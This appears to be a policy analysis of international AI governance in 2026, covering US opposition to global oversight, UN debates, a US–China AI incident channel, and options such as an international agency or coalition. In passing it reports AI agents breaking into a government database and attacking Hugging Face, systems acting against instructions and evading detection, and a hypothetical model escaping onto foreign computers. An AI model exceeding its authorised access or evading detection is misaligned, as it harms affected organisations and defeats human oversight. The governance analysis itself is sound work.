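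The United States has, if anything, grown more opposed to global governance of AI since September 2025, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected it at the UN. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Trump opposed global rules again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

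The United States has not always taken this position. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the first Trump administration endorsed international AI principles in 2019 and helped found a global partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration then led a General Assembly resolution on AI. CSIS attributes the change partly to a belief that international bodies slow innovation and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. The second Trump administration prefers to set standards by exporting American technology.

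The United States therefore objects specifically to institutions that give other states a say over American companies. The same government voted against the UN's AI panel in February and agreed to an AI incident channel with China in September. Drafters should not assume that the refusal will last, and could allow the United States to join later without letting it reopen every rule.

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September and 24 November. In November he also asked states to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). CSIS sees China's support as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence among developing countries. That may be so, but China also has an ordinary interest in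 rules it helps to write, and many developing countries share its complaint that rich states dominate the field.

Russia insists on national control, intergovernmental talks and consensus. This would let it take part in everything and block anything it disliked.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made the broadest request. On 24 November he called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring. The article does not report him saying who would do the overseeing or how they would deal with a state that refused. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether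 to pursue the idea.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, and is therefore a matter of international security. Its case grew stronger that morning, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

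Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, warned that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He wanted shared incident reporting and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues had written that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, but in Xinhua's account of the meeting he did not ask for one.

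Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was attacked by the OpenAI agents in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

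States have already banned biological weapons, the example Amodei chose, but an attempt to add inspections to the treaty failed in 2001. A new promise not to use AI for such weapons would be easy to sign but just as hard to check, unless governments also agreed to the verification systems.

These proposals mostly concern companies. A rule that made OpenAI publish its agents' records would not apply to an intelligence agency running a copy of the same model. The companies' heads also have commercial reasons to prefer common standards, so they don't have to meet different rules in each country. None of this makes the proposals worse, but governments could adopt nearly all of them without revealing anything about their own secret uses of AI.

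尚 and 谭 report that the foreign ministers of France and Britain supported stronger safeguards. The Council made no decision on a new body. If it votes on one, either the United States or Russia could veto it.

### What China says and what it discloses

At the September meeting, Fu said that states should be cautious and responsible in developing military AI, avoid an arms race, and make sure that people always have the final decision, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China had made similar points in a 2021 position paper for UN weapons talks.

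China has disclosed little that would let anyone check its conduct. It publishes total military spending with only a broad breakdown, and is not known to have published rules for its forces comparable to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Much of what outsiders know comes from purchase notices. Researchers at Georgetown University found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 records that Chinese military units and defence firms had put online in 2020. These notices were posted for suppliers, not to report to other governments.

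At a conference on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". China attended but did not endorse it.

Fu's warning about overstretching national security was mainly a complaint about American export controls, but it applies to China too. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", without clearly defining the phrase. A foreign inspector who asked a Chinese company about its sales to the armed forces could break this law.

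The United States discloses more about its military AI than China does, though much of that comes through budgets, leaks and officials' remarks, and it is no more open about the NSA's operations than China is about those of its own agencies. China has given up very little so far by supporting a UN role, because the UN panel is not allowed to examine military AI. A better test of that support would be whether China would accept the panel reviewing published evidence about Chinese military systems.

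### The US–China agreement on AI incidents

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

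Later that week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments published their agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". It also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November".

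Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or mentions systems run by armed forces and intelligence agencies. Both also omit Bessent's condition about national security. At the same summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details and treats the memorandum and the AI channel as separate matters.

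The Hugging Face break-in shows how much this leaves open. If the channel had existed in July, the United States would have had to decide whether an attack by one American company's agents on another American company counted as an incident. If the agents had belonged to the NSA, the United States could have argued that the matter was military and should be handled elsewhere, or that the attack was an operation rather than an incident.

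Chinese commentators noticed the gaps too. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November. The unsettled questions it lists include which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly to report it, what information to share and what happens if a state fails to report.

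By mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

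It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry declined to give a date, according to a brief Wallstreetcn report. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the report gives no text of an agreement. Five days after the meeting, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as set for November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session.

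Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen, an agreement between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, so its exact wording is uncertain, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each target to switching a system on. Neither country has offered the other a way to check compliance.

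### Four responses to a refusal

Other governments can respond to a refusal in at least four ways. None gives them access to the refusing state's secrets, so the choice depends mostly on what each response can achieve without that access.

| Response | What it would cover | Access to secrets | Likelihood of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian-only agency | The largest companies' training runs and data centres | Commercial secrets, under agreed limits; no intelligence work | Low for the United States at present; uncertain for China |
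| A coalition without the refusing state | Members' own territory, and products sold there | Members' secrets, if they agree; none of the refusing state's | High among willing members; the refusing state need not agree but can retaliate |
| A bilateral channel between rivals | Serious incidents in the two leading AI powers | Whatever each chooses to report | Already given, in outline |
| A panel using public evidence | Anything published or visible from outside, within its mandate | None, apart from leaks | Not needed for research, but needed for a UN mandate and budget |

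#### A civilian-only agency

Belfield (2024) makes the most detailed of these proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance, and promote research and shared benefits. Belfield wants the system to concentrate on the five to ten companies with the largest projects, so in practice the agency would be mainly civilian, although the proposal does not rule out military AI at the outset.

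It would grow in five steps:

1. National AI institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share results and develop common methods.
3. Governments turn these methods into agreed safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency compares what companies do with what they promised, and tries out remote checks that use cryptography.
5. Inspectors begin trial audits of data centres.

A separate agreement would reward states for joining by letting only those with a certified system of regulation import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers.

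The best argument for the agency is that it can start small. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its inspections are now intrusive, and by Belfield's count 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. An AI agency that tried to cover military AI from the start would probably never be established.

But nearly seventy years after the IAEA was founded, the five recognised nuclear powers still choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection, and they exclude their weapons. An AI body that started with companies could likewise become thorough everywhere except inside the most powerful states' government agencies.

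The reward of access to chips also works badly on the states most likely to refuse. The United States is home to the leading designer of AI chips and controls much of their export, so nobody could credibly threaten to cut it off. China already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry. Threatening to withhold chips would work mainly on countries that have neither frontier models nor many chips.

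Critics say that governments disagree about the danger, and Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. That has partly happened. The US government now takes the hacking abilities of new models seriously enough to let the NSA decide which ones to examine. But it still rejects an international agency, so agreement about the danger was not enough to win its support for one.

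A less intrusive body would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023, on the model of international aviation and shipping bodies, and Belfield contrasts it with the agency. The certifying body would check whether a country's own regulator does its job, and would need to see fewer trade secrets. For the United States, however, it would have to judge a process that is partly classified.

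#### A coalition without the refusing state

In 2001 the United States rejected both the biological weapons protocol and the Kyoto Protocol. Other governments gave up on the weapons protocol but carried on with Kyoto, which took effect in 2005 without the United States. A coalition can therefore continue after a powerful state refuses to join, and can write stronger rules than it could if that state took part in the negotiations. The state may join later, or change its behaviour because its companies want to sell to the members.

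The last of these is a coalition's main source of power over AI. An American developer that wants European customers has to follow European law, whatever the US government thinks of global governance. President Macron told the General Assembly in September that countries need the capacity to audit models themselves. A group of states could share the cost of audits and accept each other's results. Parts of the refusing country may also help. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could try out cooperation before the federal government was ready.

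CSIS argues that meaningful global governance of AI is difficult without the country that leads the technology. When the United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, other countries could still estimate its emissions from fuel statistics. A coalition can test the commercial version of an American AI model but has no comparable way to assess what a government agency has added to it. Members might also open their own data centres to inspection while a rival kept its closed.

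A powerful state can also punish people or states for taking part in a body it refuses to join. The United States never joined the International Criminal Court and has imposed sanctions on its judges and prosecutors. An AI coalition whose members rent their computing power from American companies would be more vulnerable to this kind of pressure than a court. Before its first dispute, the coalition should know where it could run its tests if those companies withdrew their services.

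#### A bilateral channel between rivals

A channel does not require the two countries to trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, argues that it only acknowledges that both are vulnerable. Named contacts, a shared scale for incidents and emergency procedures could help each side establish what happened before blaming the other. The channel also involves the two governments whose companies and agencies have most of the world's advanced AI, and it is the only proposal they have already agreed to.

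Past channels between the United States and China have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts whether the two governments would use an AI channel effectively. Lim and Kok note that the plan lacks a role for companies, even though companies will usually be the first to know about an incident.

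The channel also leaves out other countries. If a model escaped in California and reached hospitals in Kenya, the United States could inform China without telling Kenya.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident offers a model for a wider duty. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which other countries learned of when workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. It requires a state to notify countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, if a reactor accident could spread significant radiation across a border. This requirement covers military reactors, but reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

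An AI version could oblige a state to warn others whenever a model gets onto foreign computers without its operator's authorisation, even if the operator is an intelligence agency. The state would report the fault and the danger but could keep the operation secret. The duty would not cover deliberate break-ins, which is a serious gap, but no spy agency would agree to report those. Governments might accept the rest because each would want to be warned about someone else's model.

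#### A panel working from public evidence

Independent researchers sometimes find what a government has not announced. In June 2021 a team at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite images to identify about 120 undeclared missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen. The team did not need China's permission. A scientific panel can do similar work on large data centres, chip sales, purchase notices and published research, even if the state refuses to cooperate.

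Such a panel also keeps its evidence open to challenge, since an accused state can examine the same satellite picture.

Public evidence is less likely to expose an adapted model, which is a file, than a missile silo, which is large. It would have revealed nothing about the three biodefence projects in 2001 if officials had not talked to reporters. Relying on public evidence also favours secretive governments, though a panel can reduce that bias by giving a range for what it may have missed in each country, with a wider range where less is public.

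The UN's panel cannot do this work on military AI under its present mandate. Governments could change that at the 2027 review by letting it use public evidence about any AI, but not giving it the right to request classified material. The United States or China might object, but neither could veto the change. If the attempt failed, a university or a group of research institutes could publish the same assessments without a UN mandate. These institutions would have less standing with governments, and would need funding that did not come mainly from one of the states they were assessing.
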